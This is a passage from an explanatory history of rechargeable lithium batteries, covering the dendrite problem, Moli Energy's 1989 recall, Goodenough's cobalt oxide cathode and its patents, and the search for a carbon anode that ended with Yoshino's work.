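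The same group tested the idea on zinc, which does not normally form mossy deposits. In a strongly alkaline solution that forms a film on the metal, zinc grew as moss at 9 mA/cm² and as well-formed crystals at 30 mA/cm². Lithium behaved similarly. At 70 mA/cm² it formed compact, uniform particles, and more than 99.9% of it could be stripped and plated again over 1,500 cycles. Complete cells that charged in under five minutes lasted at least 350 cycles.

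The experiments behind this result and the advice to charge slowly covered different conditions, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Zheng and colleagues used charging currents far above those of a commercial cell in the 1980s. They also plated lithium onto carbon-fibre cloth, whose large surface area probably lowered the true current density. Battery makers in the 1980s could make their cells last longer by charging them slowly, but they had no way to make lithium plate evenly.

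### Moli Energy

Moli Energy began in 1977 near Vancouver. It grew out of the laboratory of Rudi Haering, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, with money from the mining company Teck. Jarratt (2020) recounts in *New lessons from the epic story of Moli Energy* that the founders wanted to be the first to sell a rechargeable lithium battery rather than to invent one.

Moli's cathode was molybdenum disulfide (MoS2), a layered solid like titanium disulfide. Stiles writes in *Performance and Safety Characteristics of Lithium-Molybdenum Disulfide Cells* that other researchers had examined the material and rejected it for practical use. With one lithium per formula unit, its theoretical capacity is 167 mAh/g, about 30% less than that of titanium disulfide. But it occurs in nature as the mineral molybdenite, so nobody has to synthesise it. The patent *Lithium molybdenum disulphide battery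 cathode* (Haering, Stiles and Brandt, 1980), first filed in 1978, describes several distinct phases that the material passes through as it takes up lithium. A cell could cycle reversibly within any one of them.

Jarratt gives the voltage of the finished cell, the Molicel, as 2.2 V, while Reddy and colleagues list 1.8 V. The higher figure is probably the voltage when charged and the lower one the average during discharge. Energy density figures range from 52 to 65 Wh/kg.

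Moli had its flagship cell in 1984 and planned two factories to make 20 million cells a year. It went public in 1986, and by 1988 its plant at Maple Ridge, British Columbia, was producing cells for Japanese phones and laptops. Its first customer was NTT, Japan's main telephone company. The Asia Business Daily's *'Sony' Camcorder Equipped with the 'Dream Battery'* reports that NTT launched the TZ-802, a portable phone with Moli's battery, in 1988.

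On 10 August 1989, one of these phones caught fire and its user suffered minor burns. Investigators traced the fire to the battery, and NTT's roughly ten thousand phones were recalled. Two days after the accident, Moli announced that a cell had short-circuited internally because it had been damaged during manufacture. This was the more hopeful explanation, because a factory can improve its handling and inspection.

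The final findings came months later and were much worse for Moli, whose development manager, David Wainwright, told Jarratt, "It was like running into a brick wall." The cause, according to the findings, was lithium metal itself, which did not suit portable electronics because people discharged them slowly over days and recharged them within hours.

The two findings are compatible. A damaged cell would fail first, but moss and loss of electrolyte affect every lithium-metal cell that people recharge often. Jarratt does not identify the report behind the later finding, but the finding matches what Tadiran's researchers later saw when they opened their own cells. Moli also planned to make 20 million cells a year, so even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 20 fires from each year's production.

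Moli had been spending about $1 million a month, and the recall stopped its sales. In October 1989 the Toronto Stock Exchange suspended its shares, and the company laid off 56 of its 192 employees. In February 1990 the government of British Columbia called in a loan, which put Moli into receivership. Within 48 hours the government announced a sale to a group of Japanese companies for C$5 million. Investors had put in $120 million, and the company still held assets of more than $58 million. Haering said the province had lent Moli about $20 million, with its patents as security. He believed the government had arranged the sale before it called in the loan.

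The new owners kept the Canadian laboratory open and switched to lithium-ion cells during the 1990s. After a merger, the company became E-One Moli Energy, which was making about 10 million cells a month by 2020.

### Other lithium-metal products

Reddy and colleagues list nine rechargeable lithium batteries that companies sold before 1991, all with anodes of lithium or a lithium alloy. The makers included Duracell, Toshiba and Bridgestone. AT&T, the parent company of Bell Laboratories, sold an AA cell that had a niobium triselenide cathode and lasted more than 200 cycles.

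*History of the lithium-ion battery* identifies four products as commercial failures. Their cathodes were titanium disulfide (in Exxon's battery), molybdenum disulfide, a vanadium oxide (V3O8) and manganese dioxide (MnO2). The makers of the molybdenum and vanadium cells withdrew them for safety reasons. The four products had different cathodes but the same kind of anode, which is strong evidence that the anode was at fault.

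Tadiran's manganese dioxide cell is the most informative of the four, because its designers came close to making it safe. Its electrolyte was lithium hexafluoroarsenate salt dissolved in dioxolane, with a small amount of a stabiliser. The mixture was liquid at normal temperatures, but above 125 °C its molecules linked into a polymer, which protected the cell against short circuits, overcharging and runaway. *Safety and performance of Tadiran TLR-7103 rechargeable batteries* reports that this protection worked when the cells were heated up to 135 °C.

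The cell also stored a lot of energy. Dan, Mengeritski and colleagues give 125–140 Wh/kg in *Performances and safety behaviour of rechargeable AA-size Li/LixMnO2 cell*. Reddy and colleagues list only 50 Wh/kg, but that is hard to reconcile with the cell's size. It held about 0.8 Ah at 3 V, or 2.4 Wh, so at 50 Wh/kg it would weigh 48 g, about twice as much as an alkaline AA cell.

Tadiran's cell could deliver more than 350 full discharges if its user charged it at about C/10, the current that fills a cell in ten hours. Faster charging shortened its life through the loss of electrolyte described above. Tadiran had reduced the danger of fire, but *History of the lithium-ion battery* attributes the product's commercial failure to the slow charging, which customers would not accept.

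### Why companies persisted, and what the recall changed

Companies were drawn to lithium mainly because it could store a lot of energy for its weight. They would lose that advantage if they gave up lithium metal. Even Sony's first lithium-ion cell stored far less energy per kilogram than Tadiran's lithium-metal cell.

The fault was also easy to underestimate because new cells worked well, and the danger grew over months as the cells used up their electrolyte. Electrochemists had learned from copper and zinc that a low enough current prevents dendrites, so it was reasonable, though wrong, to expect the same of lithium. Every new electrolyte or alloy brought some improvement, so the remaining problem could seem solvable with further engineering. For much of this period, researchers also had no satisfactory carbon anode to use instead.

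Asahi Kasei had applied for its patent on a carbon anode in 1985, four years before the fire, so the search for an alternative to lithium metal was already under way when Moli recalled its cells. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes dendrites as part of the reason researchers had turned to cells in which both electrodes host lithium ions. The recall removed the leading lithium-metal competitor and made the danger public. The Asia Business Daily reports that it also made Asahi Kasei's researchers more cautious about their own battery, which now had to undergo thorough explosion tests. Lithium-metal research continued on a smaller scale, and Tadiran's engineers were still publishing on their cell in 2000.

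### Lithium-metal anodes today

Rechargeable lithium-metal batteries now have a few specialised uses. Small coin cells keep clocks and memory chips running when the main power is off. A Panasonic cell of about 5 mAh can supply only around 10 microamperes and takes about 30 hours to charge, so it charges and discharges slowly, as Exxon's watch cell did. The French company Bolloré put much larger lithium-metal batteries into its Bluecar electric cars and its buses. These batteries use a solid polymer electrolyte instead of a liquid one, and Reddy and colleagues note that they have to run hot because the polymer conducts poorly at room temperature.

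Several companies are developing cells for phones and ordinary electric cars. Samsung researchers reported 1,000 cycles in 2020, at 60 °C and 20 atmospheres of pressure. QuantumScape, an American company, told shareholders in early 2022 that a ten-layer cell had completed 800 cycles at 3.4 atmospheres. These results far exceed anything from the 1980s, but applying pressure or heat adds weight and cost to a battery pack.

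Lithium can grow through the solid barriers that many developers hope will stop it. Bai and colleagues tested a ceramic membrane with pores smaller than 200 nanometres, too narrow for the whiskers of mossy lithium. At 10 mA/cm², below the limiting current, the membrane bulged but held back all the lithium. At 50 mA/cm², branched dendrites grew through the pores and shorted the cell. In the simulations of *Phase field simulation of dendrite growth in solid-state lithium batteries* (2025), dendrites also grew into a solid electrolyte within seconds, and a soft material did little to hold them back.

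Researchers have not settled why whiskers form. Zheng and colleagues trace them to competing reactions at the surface, while *Stress-driven whisker formation in lithium metal batteries* (2025) attributes them to mechanical stress. In March 2026 another group reported that the film around a dendrite makes it stiff enough to pierce an electrolyte but also brittle, so pieces break off and become dead lithium.

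The makers of lithium-ion batteries avoided the dendrite problem in 1991 without solving it. They stored lithium inside carbon, where it does not need to form a metal surface. This gave the anode only about a tenth of lithium metal's theoretical capacity per gram. Lithium can still plate onto the outside of the graphite if the charging current is too high.

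## What did the cobalt oxide cathode change?

Lithium cobalt oxide (LiCoO2) raised the cathode's voltage against lithium metal from about 2.2 V, in Exxon's titanium disulfide cell, to 3.9 V. Replacing the lithium metal anode with a material that holds lithium inside it lowers a cell's voltage. Exxon's cell had little margin for that loss, but a cell with the new cathode could still be competitive. The compound is also made with lithium already in it, so the anode can start without any. John Goodenough's group at the University of Oxford identified it as a cathode in 1979 and published the results in 1980.

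### Why sulfides could not give a higher voltage

Goodenough, a physicist, had studied metal oxides at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory before he moved to Oxford in 1976. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pathway to Discovering Practical Cathode Materials for the Rechargeable Li+-ion Battery*, Goodenough (2019) recalls the reasoning that led him to oxides. Dendrites ruled out a lithium metal anode, but a host anode would lower a sulfide cell's voltage too far for it to compete with nickel–metal hydride batteries. No other layered sulfide would give a higher voltage, so the cathode had to be an oxide.

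Nickel–metal hydride batteries went on sale only around 1989, so the lecture is probably not an exact account of what he thought in the 1970s. But his group was considering other anodes at the time. Phil Wiseman, a chemist in the group who drafted the 1980 paper, later quoted its proposal for "an insertion compound of low work function for the negative electrode". A material with a low work function holds its electrons weakly, as a good anode should.

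The electrons' energy levels set the voltage limit. When a lithium ion leaves the cathode during charging, an electron leaves too, from the highest occupied energy level in the solid. The lower that level, the more energy the charger must supply and the more the cell returns during discharge. In titanium disulfide, that level belongs to titanium. A metal that holds its electrons more tightly, such as cobalt that has already lost three, has a lower level and should give a higher voltage.

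In a sulfide, this works only up to a limit. *A reflection on lithium-ion battery cathode chemistry* (Manthiram, 2020) explains that sulfur's electrons occupy a band of energy levels, and the metal's level is useful only while it lies above that band. If it lies lower, charging removes electrons from the sulfur instead, and the sulfur ions form pairs. This keeps sulfide cells below 2.5 V. Oxygen binds its electrons more tightly than sulfur does, so its band lies lower and an oxide cathode can reach about 4 V.

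### Starting with a full host

Whittingham had started with an empty host, titanium disulfide, and filled it with lithium. Goodenough could not do the same with a layered oxide. Weak attraction holds the sheets of titanium disulfide together, but in an oxide of the formula MO2, where M is a metal, the negatively charged oxygen layers repel each other too strongly to stack. LiMO2 compounds do form layers, because the positive lithium ions between the sheets hold them together. The chemists therefore had to start with a full host and find out how much lithium they could remove before the structure collapsed.

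Participants remember the origin of this idea differently. Goodenough credits a 1978 undergraduate thesis on the structures of LiMO2 compounds, which reminded him of his work on lithium nickel oxides in the 1950s. Wiseman (2017), in *As pure as the driven snow*, a memoir for the Oxford chemistry department's magazine Periodic, recalls raising the question himself during a discussion at Goodenough's blackboard. He adds that a colleague, Bill England, had exchanged the lithium in LiCrO2 for other ions at low temperature, which suggested that lithium could move through such solids.

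A rival group in Bordeaux had already made a similar compound, sodium cobalt oxide, with up to a tenth of its sodium missing. The group used high temperatures, which destroy oxides missing much more of their lithium or sodium. Wiseman thought the Bordeaux chemists needed only to pull the ions out with an electric current at room temperature to make the discovery.

Goodenough knew from earlier research that chromium, cobalt and nickel all had low enough energy levels. Cobalt turned out to be the easiest to use. Manthiram, who joined Goodenough's group in the 1980s, explains that the chromium compound is hard to charge and that some nickel ions move into the lithium layers, where they obstruct the lithium. Cobalt and lithium ions differ enough in size and charge to form separate layers. Cobalt oxide also conducts electrons like a metal once some of the lithium has left.

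### The Oxford experiments

Koichi Mizushima, a physicist from the University of Tokyo, spent a year on the measurements. Wiseman told Cath Harris in *Celebrating a better battery* (2010) that Mizushima did most of the work but never received much recognition for it. Phil Jones, an undergraduate, helped with chemical analysis and X-ray measurements.

*Electrochemical cell with new fast ion conductors* (Goodenough and Mizuchima, 1981), the group's US patent, describes the procedure and misspells Mizushima's name. The chemists pressed lithium carbonate and cobalt carbonate into pellets, heated them in air at 900 °C for 20 hours, then fired them twice more. This was much simpler than Whittingham's laboratory method for titanium disulfide. They built a cell with the resulting oxide as one electrode, lithium metal as the other, and lithium tetrafluoroborate in propylene carbonate as the electrolyte,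 then charged it to draw lithium out of the oxide.

The cell's voltage of nearly 4 V might have been breaking down the electrolyte and distorting the readings. To check, the researchers repeated the measurements with a vanadium oxide electrode instead of lithium, which lowered the voltage, and got the same results. The cathode charged and discharged reversibly between Li0.99CoO2 and Li0.5CoO2 at currents of up to 4 mA/cm².

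Lithium diffused through the oxide at about 5 × 10⁻⁹ cm²/s, roughly half the rate in titanium disulfide. An ion takes approximately L²/D to travel a distance L, where D is the diffusion rate. For a powder grain with a radius of 5 micrometres, that is about 50 seconds, so diffusion would not stop a cathode made of such grains from charging in an hour.

X-rays showed that the layers stayed intact as half the lithium left. The crystal expanded by 2.4% perpendicular to the layers and shrank by 0.3% along them. Titanium disulfide does the opposite, expanding when lithium enters. The difference supports Goodenough's picture, in which lithium ions hold together sheets that repel each other.

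The group could remove more than 90% of the lithium once without damage, but Wiseman recalls in Periodic that the cathode deteriorated if they repeatedly removed more than half. Manthiram attributes this to the same energy levels that make the voltage high. Cobalt's energy level overlaps the top of oxygen's band, so after about the halfway point charging starts to remove electrons from the oxygen, and the crystal releases oxygen gas. This gas is also a fire hazard in a cell full of organic solvent.

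### Why the new cathode needed a different anode

Goodenough and Mizuchima calculate an energy of 1.11 kWh/kg for cobalt oxide against lithium metal, compared with 0.48 kWh/kg for titanium disulfide. The cobalt oxide figure holds only if nearly all the lithium comes out of the cathode. With only half of it usable, most of the advantage disappears.

The table compares the two cathodes first with a lithium metal anode and then with one of petroleum coke, the carbon used in the first commercial cells. Each cathode's weight includes its lithium, which lowers titanium disulfide's capacity from the usual 239 mAh/g to 225 mAh/g. The table uses an average voltage of 2.2 V for titanium disulfide, slightly above the 2.1 V implied by the patent's energy figure. Cobalt oxide has a capacity of 137 mAh/g at 3.9 V. Coke holds about one lithium ion for every twelve carbon atoms, half as many as graphite,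 so its capacity is 186 mAh/g. Its potential is about 0.5 V.

| Cathode | Anode | Cell voltage | Active material for 1 Ah | Energy per kg of active material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium disulfide | Lithium metal | 2.2 V | 4.4 g | about 500 Wh |
| Cobalt oxide | Lithium metal | 3.9 V | 7.3 g | about 530 Wh |
| Titanium disulfide | Coke | 1.7 V | 9.8 g | about 170 Wh |
| Cobalt oxide | Coke | 3.4 V | 12.7 g | about 270 Wh |

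With a lithium metal anode, titanium disulfide and cobalt oxide cells store almost the same energy per gram of active material, because cobalt oxide's higher voltage only makes up for its lower capacity. With a coke anode, the cobalt oxide cell stores about one and a half times as much as the titanium disulfide cell. Coke lowers either cell's voltage by half a volt, which is 23% for titanium disulfide but 13% for cobalt oxide. It also adds 5.4 g per ampere-hour, which more than doubles the weight of active material in the lighter titanium disulfide cell.

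The calculation leaves out the foils, electrolyte and casing, the surplus lithium that a real lithium-metal cell needs, and the lithium that coke permanently uses up on the first charge. If coke used up a fifth of the lithium, both coke cells would store less, but the ratio between them would still be about 1.5. With graphite, a better anode at 0.17 V and 372 mAh/g, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

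Volume can matter as much as weight in a portable device, and cobalt oxide does better on volume. Its density is about 5.0 g/cm³, against 3.1 for lithium-filled titanium disulfide, so the two materials take up nearly the same space per ampere-hour. Since the cobalt–coke cell has twice the voltage, it stores about twice as much energy in the same volume of active material.

These figures support Goodenough's judgement about sulfides. Sony's first cell stored 80 Wh/kg, about 30% of the figure for its active materials alone. At the same percentage, a cell of titanium disulfide and coke would have stored about 50 Wh/kg, roughly as much as a good nickel–cadmium cell, so it would have offered customers little. Most of the benefit came from changing both electrodes, since cobalt oxide without a new anode would have left the dendrite problem unsolved and added almost no energy per kilogram.

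The last claim of the Oxford patent describes a cell in which both electrodes host lithium. It pairs the new cathode with an anode of titanium disulfide, which had been Exxon's cathode. This cell would avoid lithium metal but give only about 1.7 V and store about 150 Wh per kilogram of active material. The new cathode's voltage was high enough to allow a safer anode, but the group had not found one that was both light and close to lithium in potential.

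### Assembly in the discharged state

A freshly made cobalt oxide cathode contains all the lithium the cell will use, and the carbon anode contains none. A newly assembled cell therefore stores no useful energy. The first charge moves about half the lithium from the cathode into the anode, and from then on the cell works like an ordinary rechargeable battery.

This makes manufacturing easier and safer. Unlike lithium metal and lithium-filled carbon, cobalt oxide and empty carbon do not react with moist air. In Physics Today's *Goodenough, Whittingham, and Yoshino share 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry*, the chemist Clare Grey describes them as materials "you could put together without a glove box". A short circuit on the assembly line also does little harm to a cell that has never been charged.

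Cobalt oxide was the first cathode to act as the source of lithium in a commercial battery. IYCr2014, the website of the International Year of Crystallography, calls it the first without limiting the claim to commercial batteries, but Exxon had already assembled a discharged cell whose LiTiS2 cathode supplied the lithium. That cell still plated lithium metal on its anode. Cobalt oxide made the same method of assembly useful in a cell without lithium metal.

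The drawback is that the cell has no spare lithium: it starts with about 1.0 times the amount that one discharge uses, whereas EIC's lithium-metal cells had a large surplus. By EIC's formula for cycle life, if the anode returned 99% of its lithium on each cycle, the cell would last (1.0 − 0.7) / 0.01 = 30 cycles, and to last 500 it would have to return 99.94%. An anode for cobalt oxide therefore had to lose much less lithium than lithium metal did.

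### Why Western companies declined a licence

Goodenough recalls that no battery company in England, the rest of Europe or the United States wanted to license the cathode, because "they could not imagine starting with a discharged battery". He said this forty years later, and the companies may have had different reasons. Makers of lead–acid and nickel–cadmium batteries routinely assembled cells from uncharged plates and charged them afterwards, so the idea can't have been strange to the whole industry. His explanation fits the makers of disposable lithium cells better, since those cells have to leave the factory charged.

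Companies also had good technical reasons to hesitate. The Oxford cell still had a lithium-metal anode, and the patent offered no practical replacement. Wiseman recalls in Periodic that Allan Jacobson, a former Oxford chemist who had moved to Exxon, told him, "You won't do it with lithium." Goodenough worried about the price of cobalt, and Wiseman about the stability of the charged oxide. When the group tried to make larger quantities, a fire broke out and they had to call the fire brigade.

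In *Materials Challenges in Electrochemical Energy Storage Systems*, Worrell (1984) still listed titanium disulfide among the most attractive electrode materials, four years after the Oxford paper. Interest declined even at Oxford as oil prices fell, and Goodenough left for Texas in 1986.

### Godshall's work at Stanford

Ned Godshall, a doctoral student at Stanford University, studied lithium cobalt oxide with Ian Raistrick and Robert Huggins at the same time as the Oxford group. Their paper on lithium–metal oxide cathodes appeared in the *Materials Research Bulletin* in 1980, about two hundred pages before the Oxford paper in the same volume. Some histories therefore credit Godshall with demonstrating the 4 V cobalt oxide cell first.

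His patent describes a different kind of battery. Raistrick, Godshall and Huggins (1982), in *Ternary compound electrode for lithium cells*, wanted to replace the corrosive iron sulfide cathodes of batteries that ran on molten salt at 350–500 °C. They tested cobalt oxide by adding lithium to it, whereas the Oxford group removed lithium. By analogy with the iron reaction that the patent spells out, the process was:

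LiCoO2 + 3Li → 2Li2O + Co

This reaction breaks up the layered host and leaves lithium oxide and cobalt metal. The cell gave 1.336 V against a lithium–aluminium anode. A later Stanford paper, *Relationships among electrochemical, thermodynamic, and oxygen potential quantities*, reports that such reactions were reversible in molten salt. The Stanford and Oxford patents happen to give the same theoretical energy for cobalt oxide against pure lithium, 1,110 Wh/kg, for quite different reactions.

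Godshall and his colleagues deserve credit for independently recognising that lithium cobalt oxide could work as a cathode. They filed a patent on 30 July 1980, in which they cited the Oxford paper. Some of the patent's claims cover any lithium cell with such an electrode, at any temperature. But it reports no experiment in which lithium left the oxide at close to 4 V, which is the process that lithium-ion batteries use.

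### The Harwell patents and Sony

According to Nordic Life Science's *John B. Goodenough*, Oxford declined to patent the cathode, and Goodenough signed the royalty rights over to the Atomic Energy Research Establishment, a government laboratory at Harwell. A member of the laboratory's staff had arranged European funding for the project. Wiseman remembers Goodenough saying at the signing that nobody would get rich from the invention.

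The dates below come mainly from the patents and from the European Patent Office's *Electrochemical cell and method of making ion conductors for said cell* (1984).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Wiseman presents early results at a private meeting in Brussels |
| 5 April 1979 | First application for the Oxford cathode, in Britain |
| 20 March to 3 April 1980 | European, US and Japanese applications |
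| June 1980 | The Oxford group's paper appears |
| 4 July 1980 | Sony applies for its own patents |
| 30 July 1980 | The Stanford group files in the United States |
| October 1980 | The European and Japanese applications become public |

Yoshio Nishi, a former director of materials research at Sony, gave the company's side at a seminar in London. In New Electronics' *Lithium ion remains the technology of choice, says battery pioneer*, he says Sony filed in July 1980, found that Goodenough had applied in April, and decided to license the patent "exclusively". The April date matches the Japanese application of 3 April. That application was still secret when Sony filed, so Sony could not have read it. But the paper had come out a few weeks before Sony filed, so the dates do not prove that Sony had the idea independently.

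Wiseman's account is less friendly. In 1989 the lawyer who had written the patents telephoned him because a large Japanese company was trying to have them overturned. The company tried again after Sony began selling batteries, this time citing the Brussels meeting of January 1979. If Wiseman's talk there had been public, it could have made the patent invalid, because it came before the first application. About fifteen years after the meeting, Wiseman helped Harwell's patent department show that the talk had been private. He writes in Periodic that the royalties then began to arrive.

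Nishi's summary leaves out this dispute. His word "exclusively" is also hard to take literally, since a joint venture of Toshiba and Asahi Kasei began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1992. The licence may have been exclusive only for a time or in certain countries.

Wiseman believed that Harwell earned tens of millions of pounds, but did not know the exact amount. His own profit over two years was £450, from a consultancy fee less the £50 he spent on a lithium-ion battery out of curiosity. Goodenough received no royalties. *John Goodenough, 1922-2023* (2023), an article by the patent attorneys Carpmaels & Ransford, attributes the patent's value to its twenty-year term. Eleven of those years had passed before Sony sold its first cell.

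## Why was a working carbon anode hard to find?

Around 1978, the French electrochemist Michel Armand proposed replacing the lithium metal anode with a second host material, so that lithium ions would move back and forth between two solids. Researchers came to call this design the rocking-chair battery. Carbon was the obvious light material for the anode. But graphite, the most orderly form of carbon, fell apart in the usual battery solvents, and researchers had little reason to expect a less orderly form to do better. Akira Yoshino's group at Asahi Kasei, a Japanese chemical company, applied for a patent on a workable carbon anode in 1985.

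M. Lazzari and Bruno Scrosati of the University of Rome had tested Armand's idea in 1980 without carbon. Their cell had an anode of tungsten dioxide (WO2) with lithium already inserted, a cathode of titanium disulfide, and an electrolyte of lithium perchlorate in propylene carbonate. It worked, which showed that a rechargeable lithium battery did not need lithium metal.

These materials would have made a poor product. Tungsten is so heavy that tungsten dioxide can store only 124 mAh/g, a third of graphite's capacity, if each formula unit takes one lithium ion. Neither material contains lithium when new, so someone had to load lithium into the anode before the cell could deliver any energy.

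### Why graphite fell apart

Jürgen Besenhard of the Technical University of Munich showed in 1974 that graphite in an organic electrolyte can take up and release lithium ions. His cells had very short lives because the solvent broke down and damaged the graphite.

Graphite is a stack of flat carbon sheets about 0.34 nanometres apart. Strong bonds join the atoms within each sheet, but only weak forces hold the sheets together. A bare lithium ion fits between the sheets and pushes them about 10% further apart. In the electrolyte, though, each ion is surrounded by a shell of solvent molecules. If an ion enters with its shell still attached (co-intercalation), it forces the sheets much further apart. The solvent then breaks down between them and flakes of graphite peel off, exposing fresh carbon where more solvent breaks down.

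The damage happens during the first charge, before the graphite has stored much lithium. A new graphite electrode starts at about 3 V against lithium metal, and charging lowers its potential. The solvent starts to react at around 0.8 V, whereas bare lithium ions enter mostly below 0.2 V. In propylene carbonate, the potential may never get that low, because the current breaks down solvent instead. Almost no lithium then comes out on discharge, even though current flowed throughout the charge.

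Chemists still disagree about what splits the sheets. *Charge-Discharge Behavior of Graphite in Propylene Carbonate-Containing Electrolytes* (2011) treats the entry of solvent-coated lithium as a plausible hypothesis. Zhao, Park and colleagues, in *Propylene carbonate (PC)-based electrolytes with high coulombic efficiency for lithium-ion batteries*, blame the gas that forms when the solvent breaks down. One such reaction turns propylene carbonate into propylene gas and lithium carbonate:

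C4H6O3 + 2Li⁺ + 2e⁻ → C3H6 + Li2CO3

A tenth of a gram of solvent produces about 24 millilitres of gas at room temperature, far more than the pores of a small electrode can hold. The two explanations are compatible, because solvent that enters with the lithium could release its gas between the sheets.

### What Basu and Yazami showed

Two groups got graphite to work as an anode by avoiding the usual solvents. Samar Basu had studied LiC6, graphite filled with lithium, at the University of Pennsylvania before moving to Bell Laboratories. Basu recalls in *Chemistry & Electrochemistry of Lithium Intercalated Carbon* that the government agencies that funded the Pennsylvania research had not foreseen its use in batteries. Wayne Worrell led a parallel project at Pennsylvania on sulfide cathodes, and contact between the two projects helped establish LiC6 as an anode.

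Basu's first battery patent, *Rechargeable battery*, filed in 1980, describes a cell that ran at about 375 °C with a molten salt electrolyte, which contained no solvent molecules that could enter the graphite. Basu measured a difference of about 35 millivolts between the graphite electrode and pure lithium before any current flowed. He then passed current in both directions, at up to 40 mA/cm², and the electrode kept working. This showed that using graphite instead of pure lithium need not lower a cell's voltage much, although the 35 millivolts applies to graphite full of lithium and the average over a whole discharge is higher.

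Basu also noted that a manufacturer could assemble the cell with lithium-free graphite and add lithium to the graphite during the first charge. But his patent was for a battery that ran too hot to use in a phone.

Basu's next cell, described in the patent *Ambient temperature rechargeable battery* (1983), worked at room temperature. He made the anode by leaving graphite rods in molten lithium at 350 °C for 18 to 24 hours, then crushing and pressing the product. The cathode was niobium triselenide, and the electrolyte was lithium hexafluoroarsenate in dioxolane, the same salt and solvent that Tadiran later used with lithium metal. Basu warned that most solvents react with LiC6 and reported that dioxolane did not. The retrospective *Early studies on anodic properties of lithium intercalated graphite* (1999) gives the cell's voltage as 2.77 V and describes its reversibility as excellent, but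 the patent gives no number of cycles.

This cell came close to a practical lithium-ion battery, but its parts did not suit mass production. Niobium triselenide contains no lithium, so all the lithium had to start in the graphite. Basu handled this lithium-loaded graphite, LiC6, in a sealed box of purified argon with about one part per million of water. A cobalt oxide cathode would have supplied the lithium and let him start with empty graphite, but it operates near 4 V, where ethers such as dioxolane tend to break down.

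In France, Rachid Yazami and Philippe Touzain replaced the liquid electrolyte with a solid polymer, polyethylene oxide, whose long chains could not slip between the graphite sheets as small solvent molecules did. In 1983 they reported that lithium could enter and leave the graphite reversibly. This showed that graphite itself could be recharged and that the liquid solvents had caused the earlier failures. The experiment did not identify a liquid electrolyte in which graphite would survive, and this kind of polymer conducts too poorly at room temperature for a portable device.

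### Yoshino's plastic anode

In 1981 Yoshino began by studying polyacetylene rather than graphite. Polyacetylene is a plastic that conducts electricity. Its carbon atoms form long chains with alternating single and double bonds, and some of the electrons in the double bonds can move along the chain. Hideki Shirakawa had made a highly conductive form of it in the 1970s.

A voltage can remove electrons from the plastic polyacetylene or add them. Most researchers removed them, which produced a material that was stable in air and water and could serve as a cathode at 4 V or more. Yoshino chose to add electrons, with lithium ions to balance their charge, because he thought a replacement for the lithium metal anode would be more valuable. The resulting material reacts with water, but a sealed battery can keep water out.

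Yoshino's group first improved the plastic polyacetylene by itself, then looked for a cathode to pair with it. Yoshino lists fifteen that were available in the early 1980s, including titanium disulfide, niobium triselenide and several vanadium oxides. None contained lithium, because their inventors had designed them for lithium metal anodes. Polyacetylene contained none either, so a cell that paired it with any of these cathodes would have had no lithium to move.

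In principle he could have put lithium into one of the electrodes beforehand, as Exxon had done with titanium disulfide and Basu with graphite. But that would have added a difficult manufacturing step, and a sulfide cathode would have given a low voltage.

Yoshino had an anode but went months without a cathode to pair with it. While clearing his office on the last working day of 1982, he found some papers he had meant to read. One was a 1980 paper by Goodenough's group at Oxford on lithium cobalt oxide, a cathode material that already contains lithium. The paper had been in print for two and a half years, and the group had written that it lacked a suitable anode.

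He tested the combination in a test tube in early 1983, and it worked. He applied for a patent on the cell the same year. The cell contained no lithium metal, and all its lithium started in the cathode.

However, polyacetylene was not good enough for a product. It deteriorated in heat, and no seal could prevent this. Its density was only 1.2 g/cm³, so the battery was much lighter than a lead–acid battery of the same capacity but not much smaller. Makers of portable devices needed to save space as well as weight.

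### The right amount of disorder

Yoshino next looked for a denser material with the same alternating bonds. Carbon has them, and its density is above 2 g/cm³. In 1984 his group tested carbons from various manufacturers as anodes, but none worked.

The sample that worked came from the company's own fibre research centre in southern Japan. The centre was developing vapour-grown carbon fibre, which it made by passing vapours such as benzene through a furnace at about 1,000 °C. The fibres grew on the furnace wall and were more crystalline than most carbons made at that temperature, but less so than graphite.

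The group's patent, *Secondary battery*, explains that earlier researchers had often wanted graphite as a cathode, to hold large negative ions such as perchlorate. A more orderly carbon was better for that purpose, so those researchers heated it to around 3,000 °C. Yoshino, Sanechika and Nakajima call it an "unexpected discovery" that carbon holds lithium better when its structure is somewhat irregular. They recommended keeping the carbon below 2,400 °C throughout production, and preferably below 1,400 °C.

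They defined the right amount of disorder with two measurements. One was the true density of the carbon, ρ, in grams per cubic centimetre. The other was the thickness of its crystals, L, in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), which they found with X-rays. A suitable carbon has a density between 1.70 and 2.18 and satisfies:

10 < L < 120ρ − 189

It also needs a surface area between 0.1 and 100 square metres per gram, because unwanted reactions occur on the surface. The table applies these rules to carbons described in the patent.

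| Carbon | Density (g/cm³) | Crystal thickness (Å) | Upper limit, 120ρ − 189 (Å) | Surface area (m²/g) | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial graphite | 2.25 | Over 1,000 | 81 | 22 | No |
| Vapour-grown fibre | 2.03 | 38 | 55 | 9 | Yes |
| Carbon from anthracene oil, heated to 1,200 °C | 2.01 | 25 | 52 | 60 | Yes |
| Activated carbon fibre | 1.70 | Under 10 | 15 | 450 | No |

The graphite crystals were at least 300 sheets thick, while those in the fibre were only about eleven. Yoshino does not say which carbons failed in 1984. If they were mostly graphites and activated carbons, the graphites would have been too orderly and the activated carbons would have had far too much surface area.

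A graphite electrode charged for an hour at 2 milliamperes in propylene carbonate, the usual solvent, could not discharge at all. In the same solvent, a thinner version of the vapour-grown fibre reversibly held 0.14 lithium ions per carbon atom, and the cell gave 3.9 V. That capacity is about 310 mAh/g, or 84% of the theoretical maximum for graphite.

These experiments tested the carbon rather than a finished battery. In the fibre cell, 5 mg of carbon faced a sheet of cobalt oxide 5 cm² in area and 1 mm thick. Even if half the sheet was empty space, it could supply about a hundred times as much lithium as the carbon could hold. The cell had a current efficiency of 93%, and at that rate a cell without spare lithium would soon run out. The group did better with other cells, and one in the patent completed 500 cycles.

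The patent covers several carbons besides the fibre, including needle coke, made from petroleum or coal pitch. This explains why histories of the battery differ. In his lecture, Yoshino credits vapour-grown fibre with completing the design, whereas *Building a better battery* (Monroe, 2020) says the discovery was heat-treated petroleum coke. The fibre was the first carbon that worked well, and Sony used coke in the first commercial cells.

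Coke contains small graphite-like regions joined by disordered carbon. The disordered carbon bonds neighbouring sheets strongly together, so solvent molecules cannot easily force them apart. *History of the lithium-ion battery* adds that the disordered surface reacts less with the electrolyte.

### The Bell Labs cell of 1986

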